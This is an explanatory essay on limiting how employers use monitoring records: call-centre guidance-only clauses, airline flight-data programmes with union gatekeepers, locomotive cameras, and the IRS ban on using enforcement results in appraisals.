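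The average call time for an office of 100 operators reveals little about any one of them. If they all handle the same number of calls and one takes 10 seconds longer per call than the rest, she raises the average by only a tenth of a second. In a team of five she would raise it by two seconds, and a manager might start looking for the cause.

The company and the union both considered the experiment a success. The office's average work time was as good as or better than that of traditionally supervised offices, and it had fewer customer complaints, fewer grievances and less absenteeism. Besides changing how work was measured, the experiment did without first-line supervisors, had operators take turns at administrative duties, and spent some of the money saved on managers' salaries on training. Any of these changes could have contributed to the results, but the results do show that operators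 could work quickly without individual timing. AT&T closed the office soon after the company's break-up, for reasons unrelated to the experiment, so it is unknown whether the arrangement would have lasted through a bad year or a change of manager.

Group figures can also create pressure from colleagues, who may know that a worker is slow even when her manager cannot see her individual figures. Pacific Western Airlines, a Canadian carrier, put up posters urging its reservation clerks to compare themselves with their colleagues and make sure they were not dragging down their team when the monthly statistics came out. The union accused the airline of setting workers against each other.

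At Ohio Bell in Cleveland, the union won a ban on secret monitoring and a different limit on the figures. Nussbaum reports that the company could still collect data on individual customer service representatives but agreed to use the data only in aggregate. This kept the detail available for planning, but a manager could also have broken the agreement and used it to rank workers by speed, and the union would have had to find out before it could stop him. A manager in Tempe would have had no figures for such a ranking.

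Canadian unions sought limits both on measuring individuals and on how employers could use the data they collected. According to the OTA, model contract language in the early 1980s allowed employers to measure the output of a section or an office but ruled out "individual work measurement". A few employers accepted such terms. The Telecommunications Workers also got British Columbia Telephone to commit to using data from the computerised cash registers in its shops for inventory and not to judge individual performance. This commitment was a contractual form of purpose limitation, and it covered the same sort of operational record that managers at the American bank had found useful.

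The evidence for a similar limit at Bell Canada is weak. CEP and Bell Canada's *Collective Agreement* (1994), the operators' contract with the company, has articles on discipline, grievances and technological change, as do the 1999 and 2009 agreements. A limit on individual work times could fit under any of these headings, but they do not show that Bell Canada accepted one or replaced individual figures with group figures.

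Bell Canada's plans in 1999 illustrate how operators could lose a contractual limit without anyone repealing it. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, reported that the company intended to buy out 900 of its 2,300 operators and move the other 1,400 to Nordia, a new company it would own jointly with an American call-centre firm. Operators who change employers this way keep their old protections only if the old contract binds the new company or their union negotiates the protections again. The 2009 agreement shows that some operator services stayed under contract with Bell Canada itself.

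### Beep tones and the failure of legislation

In 1983, West Virginia passed a law requiring a beep on the line whenever a supervisor was listening, and a published notice warning customers that employers might observe their calls. The OTA cites evidence that operators' productivity and customer satisfaction remained high while the law was in force. The evidence came from C&P's own service indicators, but the union supplied them to the OTA.

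The state repealed the law in 1986, after several employers had objected to it and AT&T had threatened to build a new credit management centre in another state. The OTA considered AT&T's threat instrumental in the repeal. A single state could not easily regulate a company that could open its next office almost anywhere. California's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it.

Employers had a reasonable objection to the beep. The C&P operator who sent customers to the wrong business could have looked up the number properly whenever he heard a beep. An employer that announces each check learns how people work when they know someone is listening, which may not help much in finding the worst conduct. A general notice that calls are sometimes monitored avoids this problem, but it leaves operators wondering whether someone is listening to each call.

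A law requiring a beep also would not have limited how employers used the calls they monitored. C&P could still have put a summary of a call in an operator's record, and an employer could still have used the call to dismiss her. She would at least have known when to be careful, but an operator worried about coaching notes reappearing in her appraisal would have benefited more from a rule on how managers used the notes.

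In April 1987 Don Edwards, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a federal bill to require a beep that both employees and customers could hear. Analysts gave it little chance of passing soon. *Growing concern about privacy on the job*, published in The Christian Science Monitor that September, reported that no bill before Congress dealt with computer monitoring, such as the tracking of average work times.

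The OTA offered Congress three broad options the same month. Congress could take no action and leave monitoring to employers and workers, perhaps making it a compulsory subject of collective bargaining or arbitration. It could commission research on whether monitoring caused harmful stress, and regulate if it did. Or it could fill gaps in the law, either by giving employees general rights at work or by restricting particular practices. Under the third option, for example, Congress could let employers collect any figures on individual performance, provided that employees could see and correct them.

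The first option would have left out most office workers, since fewer than 20 per cent belonged to unions. The second depended on research that could separate the effects of monitoring from those of heavy workloads, poor equipment and other causes of stress in the same offices. A right to see and correct the figures would have covered workers without a union and did not depend on medical evidence. It would have helped workers whose figures were wrong, for example because the computer had been slow that day, but not those whose employer used accurate figures to evaluate them after collecting the figures only to plan shifts.

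In the early 1990s Senators Paul Simon and Paul Wellstone sponsored the Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act, which covered electronic monitoring more generally. In a prepared statement for a Senate hearing, Simon cited the OTA's 1987 report and said the bill, S. 516, did not prohibit monitoring and was "simply a notification bill". He may have been trying to reassure employers, who had defeated even a beep requirement in West Virginia. Congress never passed the bill. American telephone workers who wanted to keep coaching records out of disciplinary cases still had to rely on their unions. Some unions later negotiated guidance-only clauses, which allow monitoring for coaching but forbid its use in discipline.

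## Call centres and guidance-only contract clauses, 1990s to 2010s

Call centres brought the telephone operator's working conditions to sales, technical support and even nursing. In 1999 the researchers Taylor and Bain described the work as an "assembly line in the head". Christl (2023) repeats the phrase in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, a study for the Viennese research group Cracked Labs, and explains how the work resembles an assembly line. Software puts waiting customers in a queue and sends the next one to a worker once she marks herself ready. It also times each call and break, much as the operators' computers did in the 1980s.

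These timings do not show whether the customer got a correct or polite answer. To find that out, somebody had to listen.

### A few calls, a score sheet and a talk

To monitor quality, a supervisor or specialist usually scored only a small sample of each worker's calls and then discussed the score sheet with her. A letter in the Communications Workers of America's contract with AT&T (CWA, 2018) sets out a detailed version of this routine. Under the letter, trained observers apply consistent standards. When they sample a particular employee's calls, they must tell her that day, and she can choose whether they sit beside her or listen remotely from within her work area. She gets feedback on every sampled call by the end of her next shift.

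A supervisor can coach a worker using a handful of calls, but needs more to compare workers fairly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one worker makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of her calls and a colleague does so in 10 per cent. If a supervisor marks five random calls from each, the chance of finding no serious mistakes is 77 per cent for the first worker and 59 per cent for the second. The colleague will often look just as good despite making mistakes twice as often. This hardly matters to a coach, who only needs a call worth discussing, but it matters a good deal if a manager uses the marks to decide who gets a bonus.

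### League tables and targets

Call centres did use their records for such comparisons. Christl, whose study includes a review of more than two decades of European research, concludes that employers use the data to rate, rank and discipline workers. Genesys software makes this easy by letting supervisors see workers by name and sort them by average call length, the time they keep customers on hold or the time they spend on breaks. It can also count how often a worker hangs up before the customer does, which could help a coach find someone who is struggling with angry callers or help a manager justify a warning.

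Employers can also display the figures on wallboards, award points for desired behaviour or attach money to the ratings. Most of Christl's evidence about these functions comes from manuals and marketing, and Christl acknowledges that it is unclear how employers in Europe use them.

Two of the vendors' own success stories suggest what some of their clients wanted. Genesys helped a Belgian telecommunications company circulate performance figures among its five call-centre contractors to encourage "bracing competition between them", which saved the company €3 million a year. The ranking compared contractors, but a contractor at the bottom had an obvious reason to look for its own slowest workers. The software company NICE supplied call monitoring for quality assurance at Teleperformance Benelux, part of a large French outsourcing group. NICE reported that silent time fell by 40 per cent and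 that the average call became 20 seconds shorter. Neither figure measures whether callers got the right answer, though they may well have appreciated the shorter calls.

Vendors also tend to give many reasons for recording calls. Christl criticises Genesys for mixing purposes so freely that it disregards purpose limitation. This mixing makes it hard to prove that an employer has moved away from the original purpose. If an employer says it records calls for training, quality, customer satisfaction and compliance, using the recordings to discipline workers does not clearly contradict those purposes, because compliance checks are supposed to find people who break rules.

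### Centres that judged workers from the start

The AA, a British motoring organisation, had a row with the GMB union over the monitoring of its call-centre staff. Personnel Today reported that the AA denied newspaper stories that it electronically tagged workers to stop them taking too many breaks. It also denied that they got only 82 minutes of free time per shift, including lunch and toilet visits. A spokesman said the AA set aside time for breaks, briefings and training, then expected staff to spend 85 per cent of the remaining time talking to customers. If it set aside 80 minutes of an eight-hour shift, for example, a worker would have to talk for 340 minutes and would have an hour for everything else.

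The GMB replied that it had complained about "electronic surveillance" and had never accused the AA of tagging anyone. Paul Maloney, a senior organiser at the union, said the AA had defended an unfair dismissal claim by showing an employment tribunal logs of a former employee's keystrokes, telephone use and other activities. He said the company had already used the same data in the disciplinary case. The AA said its monitoring policy followed industry best practice and was no different from that of many other call centres.

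Even on the union's account, the AA had not turned a self-improvement tool into a means of evaluating staff. It had openly set a target for talking time, and there is no evidence that it had told staff it would use the logs only for coaching or planning. An employer facing an unfair dismissal claim also has to explain why it dismissed the person, and a log gives the tribunal more precise evidence than a supervisor's recollection. The GMB reasonably objected to the intensity of the monitoring, which Maloney said ran to the second, but limiting how the AA used its records would only partly have answered that objection.

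AT&T Mobility was similarly open about evaluation. In a letter of agreement, the company and the union described call observation as a tool for both evaluating employees and developing their skills (CWA, 2015). Managers would generally discuss the results within the employee's next two working days. The letter does not limit discipline. Under a separate letter, the company will normally take disciplinary action within 30 days of learning about an event, so a manager who discovers an old recording can still act on it.

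The same union therefore had very different terms in two parts of AT&T, and an employee's protection depended more on which contract covered her than on what equipment her supervisor used.

### What the clauses forbid

Kresge (2020) reviewed American union contracts in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, written for the labour research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Clauses giving workers and unions the right to know about monitoring were among the most common. Only a few contracts limited the use of the data in evaluation. Kresge's examples include the contracts of professional basketball, baseball and American football players, which keep data from sensors or similar devices out of pay negotiations. Call-centre unions have mostly accepted weaker protections, unsurprisingly, since a call centre can usually replace an agent more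 easily than a club can replace a star player.

A guidance-only clause is one of the stronger protections a call-centre union has obtained. The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC), which represents federal employees, won one for its members in call centres. Law Insider's *Call Centre Employees* reproduces two versions of the union's summary of the clause. In the shorter version, the employer agrees to use call monitoring for guidance and feedback. The longer version adds the word "only" and rules out disciplinary use. Under the shorter wording, an employer could argue that other uses were not excluded.

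Even the longer version does not mention pay, promotion, appraisal or the renewal of a temporary contract. A manager who turns someone down for promotion after hearing a bad call can argue that this is not discipline. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as "monitoring". If a manager replays a recording after a customer complains, the union may call it monitoring and the employer may call it investigating a complaint. Unresolved disputes can go to the federal labour board, but the board does not appear to have published a decision on the clause, so it is unclear how much the clause protects a worker whose employer is determined to get round it.

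PSAC's *Union Proposal* (2014), drafted for a different set of negotiations, would have closed one of these gaps by banning the use of electronic monitoring to evaluate performance or gather evidence for discipline. The only exception was for discipline resulting from a criminal act. Few employers would willingly accept this, because they could not use monitoring against a worker who hung up on callers all day, which is not a crime.

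Some employers give a similar assurance without putting it in a contract. Wunderlin, an officer of an Australian public-service union, told members that the agency NSWTG had said it was recording calls for quality control and would not use the recordings "in any disciplinary sense". A union can at least quote such an assurance in a grievance, but an employer can usually change a policy without negotiating, which it can't do with a contract.

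### Exceptions and who applies them

AT&T's 2018 letter allows the company to discipline an employee because of individual call sampling, but only if efforts to develop her have failed or in cases of "gross customer abuse, fraud, violation of privacy of communications".

The first three exceptions cover serious misconduct, although someone still has to decide when rudeness becomes gross abuse. The last could cover almost any fault. For example, a worker who keeps quoting the wrong tariff has not abused or defrauded anyone, but after enough coaching her manager can decide that it has failed and begin disciplinary action. The letter does not specify how many sessions she must have or how long she has to improve. Her coaching notes then become evidence that the company tried to help her, so she may be wise to be careful about what she admits, even in the first session.

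AT&T could fairly answer that no company can indefinitely employ someone who keeps giving customers wrong information, and that the letter at least requires it to try coaching first. The manager makes the initial judgement. The union can challenge it through the grievance procedure and then before an arbitrator, who would have to decide what counts as a proper attempt at coaching.

A stricter rule applies to what the letter calls process monitoring, in which observers listen to calls without targeting a particular employee. They can listen remotely and without notice, but AT&T may not appraise or discipline anyone based on these calls. There is no exception for fraud or abuse. If an observer hears an employee insulting a customer, the company needs other evidence, such as a complaint from the customer, to discipline him. It can start sampling his calls individually, but it has to warn him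 on the day, so he will probably behave better than usual on those calls.

The letter also covers new technology for recording calls and screens. If the union believes AT&T has broken its duty to give notice of such technology, it can take the dispute to a neutral third party. If the third party agrees with the union, it clears the employee's file and, for a manager's first breach, suspends the system for that manager's team for 30 days. After further breaches in the same work centre, the suspension covers the whole centre for 60 days. This process covers only disputes about notice, so an employee who thinks her coaching ended too soon has to use the ordinary grievance procedure.

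The letter also benefited AT&T by cancelling all past practices and local agreements that restricted monitoring, so any office that had negotiated stronger limits lost them.

Sole-basis clauses allow monitoring data in disciplinary cases but require other evidence too; in Kresge's summary, such data "may not be the sole data used for disciplinary proceedings". Their effect depends on what counts as other evidence. Suppose a supervisor plays a worker a recording of her hanging up on a customer, and she admits it. The employer now has a confession as well as the recording, but would not have had the confession without the recording. An arbitrator could accept the confession as other evidence or insist on evidence that did not come from monitoring, such as a customer's complaint. A union that wants the stricter reading would be wise to write it into the clause.

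Some other contracts Kresge reviewed allow disciplinary use only after certain crimes, accidents or cases of imminent danger. Others give the union access to recordings before disciplinary proceedings begin. This lets the worker look for the part of a call that helps her, such as the ten minutes of abuse before she lost her temper, though the employer can still use the call.

### Notice and the number of calls

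Workers may not know that managers are listening until discipline begins. The Massachusetts Appeals Court described such a case at MassHealth, the state's public health-insurance programme, in *Commonwealth v. Commonwealth Employment Relations Board* (2022). Managers listened to calls between staff and the public without telling the union, which found out only when MassHealth summoned eleven employees to investigatory interviews in April 2019. MassHealth disciplined all eleven that summer.

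MassHealth said that the employees had put callers on mute to appear to be working while the callers waited and eventually gave up. The union denied this, and the court was not deciding who was right. If MassHealth's account was correct, advance notice might have hidden the conduct from managers, as a beep might have hidden the C&P operator's shortcut. But MassHealth had never disciplined these staff over how they handled calls. When the public had complained, it had told the employee concerned. The employees therefore had some reason to expect a conversation rather than a penalty, and notice of the new practice would have corrected that expectation.

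A union can also try to define which faults secret listening may be used to find. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, summarised a 2000 dispute at the US Social Security Administration in which the union wanted a definition of the "conduct problem" that unannounced monitoring was meant to detect. The union proposed a definition that included rudeness and hanging up without cause. Such a list helps workers who are merely slow or unsure of the rules, because a manager who hears them struggling cannot easily call it misconduct.

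Limiting how many calls an employer may monitor would address a different abuse, in which a manager keeps listening to one employee until she makes a mistake. AT&T's 2018 letter sets no such limit, so a manager can sample the same employee's calls every day, provided that the employee gets notice and feedback each time. Giving feedback takes observers' time, which probably discourages such frequent monitoring.

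Random selection offers some protection even without a cap. In another dispute that OPM summarised, a federal panel ordered that the union receive, at the end of each month, a list of the randomly selected employees whose calls had been subject to observation. If the same name keeps appearing, the union can question whether the selection was really random.

The broadest restriction came from Evoque, which took over AT&T's data centres in 2019. In its *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2019) with CWA, Evoque promised, without exception, not to monitor employees electronically or use electronic monitoring "as a basis for discipline". The agreement covered technicians and operations specialists, not call-centre staff, so a cap on monitored calls would have made little sense. Evoque also gave up less than a call centre would have, because it did not need to check how these employees spoke to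 customers.

The promise is so short that it creates uncertainties. It does not define electronic monitoring, so if a technician said he had checked a server room at midnight and the door log showed he had not been there, an arbitrator would have to decide whether the log was monitoring or ordinary building security. Exceptions can weaken a clause, but they also show that both sides have thought about the difficult cases.

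The ban survived a round of bargaining word for word in the 2022 contract between CWA and Evoque, although that contract replaced an older commitment on subcontracting with looser language about staffing. AT&T's 2018 contract also has a clause for employees who move to a new owner, the kind Bell Canada's operators needed in 1999. A company that buys part of AT&T along with its employees must accept the whole contract, but can reopen negotiations 18 to 24 months after the sale.

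### AT&T's attempts to change the letter

AT&T tried to loosen its monitoring letter in at least two rounds of bargaining. CWA's *AT&T "Legacy T" Bargaining Report #28*, a bulletin from the 2009 talks, says that before the union won the letter, members "lived in constant fear" of secret monitoring, and managers who wanted to get rid of someone could keep listening until they had an excuse. The union was trying to rally its members during a dispute, so it had reason to make the past sound as bad as possible. But its account resembles one the Office of Technology Assessment heard in the 1980s about a supervisor at a government agency.

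According to the same bulletin, AT&T wanted to monitor a certain number of calls secretly and to discipline employees on the basis of both individual and process monitoring, but it did not succeed. In its *AT&T "Legacy T" Bargaining Report #63*, CWA lists the elimination of the letter among the demands the company failed to win, and complains that AT&T presented the return of existing rights as a concession. A union may have to use some of its bargaining strength just to keep a clause it already has.

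AT&T tried again in 2015. Bates, Unger and colleagues told union members in *AT&T Legacy T Bargaining Report #32* that the company had wanted to coach and discipline individuals for what observers heard during process monitoring, and to end call-centre workers' right to have the observer sit beside them. The union again kept the old wording.

AT&T had a serious reason to care about what happened on its calls that spring. Bates, Unger and colleagues reported in *AT&T Legacy T Bargaining Report #25* that the company faced a $25 million fine over data breaches affecting 280,000 customers. Workers at call centres in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines had passed on confidential information, which criminals apparently used to unlock stolen phones. The union responded by proposing to bring the work back to the United States. Neither side's position follows directly from the breaches, because the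 workers responsible were not covered by the American contract and American employees might also sell customers' details.

By 2018 the letter had changed to let AT&T document an individual employee's results from process monitoring and discuss them with her to improve her performance, although the company still could not appraise or discipline her on that basis. This looks like the coaching part of what it had asked for in 2015. The change may well help employees, who can learn from more of their calls. It also means that a manager has written notes on a named employee's mistakes and must not let them influence her appraisal. Checking whether the notes influenced an appraisal is harder than checking whether they exist.

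### The authentication ruling

Telephone company employees must check that a caller is entitled to information about a customer's account before discussing it. CWA's *Electronic Monitoring Stipulation*, a notice that does not name the company involved, concerns an arbitration about employees who skipped this check. The arbitrator ruled that the company could discipline them for it.

The union thought the ruling was unclear about how far this permission went, so it negotiated a stipulation, a signed agreement with the company, confirming that the ruling applied only to failures to authenticate customers. Without the stipulation, the company might have cited the ruling in the next case about a different compulsory step, such as reading out the terms of a contract. Call centres have many compulsory steps, and an exception for all of them would have removed most of the protection.

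AT&T's 2018 letter shows that such disputes can arise even when a contract lists its exceptions. One exception covers violating the privacy of communications. It clearly applies to an employee who gives a stranger someone else's call records. It is less clear whether it applies to an employee who recognises a regular customer's voice, skips the security questions and gives the right person the right information. She has broken a rule meant to protect privacy, but nobody's privacy has suffered. The company would say that employees must follow the rule every time because they cannot reliably recognise a fraudster, while the union would say that a missed question calls for coaching.

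The stipulation settled the scope of the ruling on paper, but a supervisor who listens to a call to check for authentication also hears the rest of it. If an employee skips the security questions and is curt with the customer, the company can discipline her only for skipping the questions, but a manager choosing between a warning and a suspension may find it hard to forget the curtness.

### Thirty days in Alberta

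An arbitrator in Alberta imposed a different set of limits in November 2018. According to OHS Insider's *Does Recording Client Calls Violate Employee Privacy?*, the Alberta Union of Provincial Employees had filed a grievance against Legal Aid Alberta for using audio recordings and screenshots to monitor employees' calls with clients. The agency argued that the recordings and screenshots were work product, like a letter or report, not personal information about its staff. The arbitrator disagreed in part, ruling that privacy law protected the material to the extent that it revealed an employee's personal work style.

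But the law also allowed employers to collect personal information for reasonable employment purposes, so the agency could keep recording, though only incoming calls. It could use the recordings only for investigating complaints, discrete training purposes and very limited random review. It had to store them securely, keep strict logs of their use and delete them after 30 days.

The time limit, unlike a ban on disciplinary use, leaves a manager no old calls to search for a reason to dismiss someone. In the earlier illustration, an employer had a 10 per cent chance of reusing a record in each year it was kept. If the risk were the same every day, keeping the record for only 30 days would reduce the chance to less than 1 per cent. That would be low enough for even a worker who could lose her job over a mistake to discuss it with a coach.

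The real risk is probably higher, because customers tend to complain soon after a bad call and managers are most likely to listen then. Deleting a recording also does not delete the notes a supervisor made while listening to it. Early deletion can also hurt the worker. If a customer accuses her of rudeness six weeks after the call, she can no longer play the recording to disprove it.

The permitted uses also leave room for discipline. Investigating a complaint can end in a warning, so an employee whose client complains has much less protection than one whose supervisor dislikes her. The agency initially decides whether a complaint is genuine and how much random review counts as "very limited". The union can challenge those decisions, and the logs should make this easier if the union can see them. For example, a manager who opens nine of one employee's calls in a week with only one complaint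 on file will have to explain the other eight.

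## Flight data and tax enforcement records: bans on use in discipline and appraisal, 1990s to today

Most of the call-centre clauses left recordings with managers and relied on them not to use the recordings for discipline. US airlines do more to keep flight data from the people who judge pilots. They remove names from the data, and only a gatekeeper outside line management can link a record to a pilot.

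In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programmes, airlines collect data from ordinary flights to find hazards before they cause accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a demonstration programme in 1995. Airlines can choose whether to take part in FOQA.

### From the sensor to the telephone call

According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a guide for airlines, sensors on the aircraft measure speed, bank angle, flap position and other values, usually once a second. A device called a quick access recorder stores the readings, sometimes of more than 2,000 kinds. Mechanics collect the storage card every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft transmits the data wirelessly. The readings go to an office that is usually part of the airline's safety department.

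Software compares each flight with limits the airline has set. For example, it might flag any flight that banks more than 45 degrees and treat 60 degrees as more serious. An analyst then checks that the reading is accurate, because a faulty sensor can also trigger a flag.

The software hides anything that could identify the crew when it first processes the data. For a limited time, the gatekeeper, normally a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, has a secure way to find out who was flying. If the monitoring team, which includes pilots and airline staff, wants to know why an aircraft banked steeply, the gatekeeper has to agree before anyone contacts the crew, and normally makes the call. Under the FAA's model plan, the office has seven working days to check the data and then permanently deletes the identifying details, so nobody can contact the crew after that.

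The airline can learn a lot without contacting individual pilots. The FAA found that combined data from many flights was more useful than the details of a single flight for tracing the causes of recurring problems. If every type of aircraft descends too fast at one airport, the cause may be how controllers direct traffic there, but if only one type does, its pilots may need different training.

An Alaska Airlines captain gave an example in *Pilots*, an article by Gates for The Seattle Times. In 2002 the airline told its Boeing 737 pilots not to raise the spoilers, the panels on top of the wings, above 270 knots. The next month it posted data showing 45 breaches, and the month after that there was one. Some pilots may have needed time to get used to the new rule, but the airline did not have to confront 45 crews to get the improvement.

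### What the federal rule covers

Airlines and pilots' unions told the FAA that they would not keep taking part in flight data programmes unless it wrote protection from enforcement into its regulations. The agency did so in 14 CFR 13.401, published in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). The rule bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. An earlier draft would have let the agency use the data for "remedial" enforcement, but the FAA dropped this from the final rule.

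It can be hard to tell from the data whether an act was deliberate. The readings may be identical whether a pilot descends too fast to make up for a delay or because a controller told her to. Somebody has to ask the crew, and the gatekeeper decides whether that happens.

The rule also protects only data that the airline has included in its approved programme. Airliners must carry a flight data recorder for use after accidents, and it measures many of the same things. The rule protects its readings only if the programme covers them.

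The FAA can withdraw its approval of the programme if an airline fails to correct a hazard found in the data, and the airline then loses protection for any data it collects afterwards. This partly resolves the problem of an employer who cannot ignore dangerous conduct found in a coaching record. An airline can often act on a hazard by changing a procedure or retraining all its pilots, without finding out who was flying.

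However, the rule binds only the FAA, so an airline could discipline its own pilots over flight data without breaking it. Pilots need a separate promise from the airline, and the FAA's model plan contains one: "no pilot shall ever be subject to disciplinary or other pejorative action" because of the programme's data. An airline with a union puts this promise in an agreement, while one without a union can issue a company policy, which it could later revise on its own. It would have to send the revised plan to the FAA, which treats a revision as accepted unless it objects within 45 days, but can still demand changes later.

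Another obstacle, besides fear of discipline, was concern that the data could become public through freedom-of-information requests or lawsuits, according to AVweb's *FOQA*. An FAA order, amended in FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), protects information that the agency receives from approved programmes against public disclosure.

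### The terms of a pilots' agreement

The *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023) sets out the terms that IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' unions, wants airlines to agree to. Under the template, the airline keeps nothing from the programme on an individual pilot's file, and pilots can refuse to be interviewed without being punished. The group running the programme can ask a pilot to do extra training, but the training cannot be a test or a form of discipline.

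The group can identify a crew to management only if every member agrees, including the union's representative. The representative then tells the pilots about the decision and that they can bring someone from the union to any interview. IFALPA does not specify what the airline may do to a pilot after such an interview, so her safest protection is the representative's power to refuse to have her identified.

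Both sides audit compliance, and either can cancel the agreement if the other misuses the data. This gives the union a stronger remedy than a grievance over one pilot's warning, because the airline could lose the whole programme. Under the template, anyone responsible for the misuse would also be held accountable.

IFALPA recognises that removing names may not keep pilots anonymous. If a report describes a hard landing at a small airport on a Tuesday, and the airline had only one flight there that day, anyone with the staff roster can work out who was flying. IFALPA's template therefore leaves the airline and the union to agree on what counts as identifiable data and how long to keep it if the law sets no minimum.

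Law Insider's *FOQA PROGRAM Sample Clauses* reproduces terms from an actual agreement between an airline and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union. The terms require both sides to agree to any change in the programme. They also cover data from flight simulators. Otherwise, an airline could judge a pilot on mistakes she made in training, even if it didn't use data from her real flights.

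### Alleged breaches

The most serious reported dispute over misuse of FOQA data was at Horizon Air, a regional airline that flies for Alaska Airlines. Gates obtained a letter in which the pilots' union, a branch of the Teamsters, alleged that managers had "maliciously and improperly" used protected data against pilots after an incident in the summer of 2018. According to the letter, the entire FOQA team, including the company's representatives, resigned as a result. The union also alleged that managers had overridden the gatekeepers' decisions and identified crews when describing incidents in training classes.

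The airline's parent company denied this. Its spokeswoman said the company had not known who the crew were in the 2018 incident and had never punished a pilot over an event that FOQA identified. Horizon's head of flight operations had listed several incidents from a couple of days before Thanksgiving that he considered unsafe, and had warned senior pilots that there would be an accident if the airline did nothing.

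No court or arbitrator has settled which account is right. If the company representatives did resign, the complaint would be hard to dismiss as a bargaining tactic. Even then, the dispute could be about embarrassing pilots in front of their colleagues, which an airline might not regard as punishment. ALPA's *Flight Safety and Monitoring Programs* defines retaliation more broadly, to include refusing to promote a first officer to captain, requiring unusual training and disparaging a pilot to other employees.

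ALPA wrote that paper during contract talks at PAL Airlines, a Canadian carrier outside the FAA rule. The company wanted a flight data programme and offered to call it non-punitive, but according to the union it rejected detailed protections. ALPA's negotiators then proposed having no programme until the two sides agreed on its terms. They wanted union gatekeepers to control access to the data, as well as a promise that it would not be used to punish pilots.

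ALPA alleges that PAL Aerospace, a sister company of PAL Airlines, dismissed a pilot because of information in the pilot's own safety report. It says most PAL Airlines pilots do not routinely file such reports, even though filing normally protects them from government fines and suspensions. The paper gives only the union's side, and ALPA was trying to win a contract. If its account is accurate, these pilots would rather risk a penalty from the regulator than report a mistake to their employer.

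### Why pilots stopped reporting at four airlines

Flight data can show that an aircraft came in too fast, but often not why, so airlines also ask pilots to report their own mistakes. In the United States, they do this through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a partnership between the airline, the FAA and usually a union. The FAA describes it as resolving safety problems "through corrective action rather than through punishment or discipline". Pilots can stop writing reports more easily than they can stop a sensor from recording.

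Pilots at four airlines stopped participating in the programmes during disputes with management. Participation lapsed at Delta Air Lines in 2006 and at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways in late 2008, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2009), an independent safety organisation. The last three programmes had to be renewed every two years and were due for renewal, so pilots could leave by declining to renew, without having to prove a breach.

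The Allied Pilots Association alleged a breach at American Airlines, saying that the airline was using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, NBC DFW reported. The union wanted stronger job protection for pilots who reported errors. The airline had taken part for 14 years, and other carriers had used its programme as a model. The Flight Safety Foundation said in *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008) that it was disappointed with both management and the union for letting the programme end during contract negotiations.

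The pilots' union at US Airways withdrew from ASAP, the airline's safety reporting programme, because it considered the existing protection against discipline too weak, although it told Cranky Flier that the airline had not disciplined anyone over a report (*US Airways Pilots End ASAP Participation*, 2008). The company said it did not want to change the programme.

Delta's lapse lasted more than two years and ended with an agreement to restart a revised programme, announced on 28 January 2009. The revised programme resembled the one at Northwest Airlines, which had merged with Delta the previous October. Of the four disputes, only Delta's had been settled when the Flight Safety Foundation described them early in 2009.

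These lapses give airlines a practical reason to keep their promises, since an airline that breaks one can lose information about hazards. They also show the drawback of giving pilots this much power. A union can withdraw to gain an advantage in contract talks, leaving passengers less protected while the two sides argue.

### Cameras in locomotives

Railways use inward-facing cameras without this kind of separation. In 2008 a commuter train whose engineer had been texting hit a freight train in Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Federal accident investigators later recommended that railways install cameras in locomotive cabs and regularly review the recordings to check that crews were following the rules.

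The Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act of 2015, which required cameras on passenger trains, openly allows railways to use the recordings to check whether crews obey the rules. It forbids railways to use a recording to retaliate against an employee, but punishing an engineer for texting while driving a train would not ordinarily count as retaliation. The engineer's manager can see the recording without going through a union gatekeeper. Because the law openly allows these checks, using a recording this way is not a drift from the cameras' permitted purpose.

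The railways' argument is strong in a case like Chatsworth, because fleet-wide figures on phone use would not stop the one engineer who keeps texting. But an engineer who nearly misses a signal because she is tired may be less willing to discuss it if her manager can check the video for other faults.

### A ban with a yearly audit

Section 1204 of the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998 bans the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, from using the results of enforcement work to evaluate employees. Unlike coaching records, these results are not collected to help tax examiners improve, but the case is relevant here because an outside inspector has checked every year whether managers obey the ban.

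Managers may not evaluate enforcement staff by the amount of tax they collect, the number of properties they seize or similar totals, and may not set quotas for them. Congress wanted decisions about taxpayers to depend on the facts of each case, not on an employee's need to reach a number. Managers can still review an individual case to see whether an employee used good judgement. The law also requires the agency to evaluate all employees on whether they treat taxpayers fairly.

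The ban on using tax enforcement records in appraisals applied to 37,062 people at the IRS in September 2024. Every three months, their managers must certify that they have not broken it. Certifying reminds managers of the rule, but it relies on them to report their own violations. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which is independent of them, therefore audits the agency's compliance every year.

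For TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025), the inspector's 26th annual review, auditors searched 3,598 performance evaluations for phrases that might refer to enforcement results. The search flagged 766 phrases in 441 evaluations, or about one evaluation in eight. The auditors then read each phrase in context and concluded that none broke the ban.

| Financial year examined | Uses of enforcement results that broke the ban |
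|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 13 |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 0 |

These figures suggest that most managers keep forbidden totals out of written evaluations, but they do not prove that the ban worked perfectly in 2024. That year's evaluations came from three units with only about a tenth of the staff covered by the ban. They did not include the small-business division, which has half of the covered staff.

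The auditors also cannot know what a manager was thinking. If he knows that one officer collected twice as much as another, gives her the higher mark and writes only that she plans her work well, TIGTA would find nothing wrong in the evaluation. The counts are therefore best understood as a minimum.

Record-keeping was worse. In a random sample of 142 files, 29 lacked proper records showing that the employee had received the standard on fair treatment. The auditors also found that 21 quarterly certifications were missing. The IRS replied that its policy let managers certify in a later quarter, which TIGTA considered a breach of the law. The IRS's interpretation of the law would probably have stood without an outside auditor.

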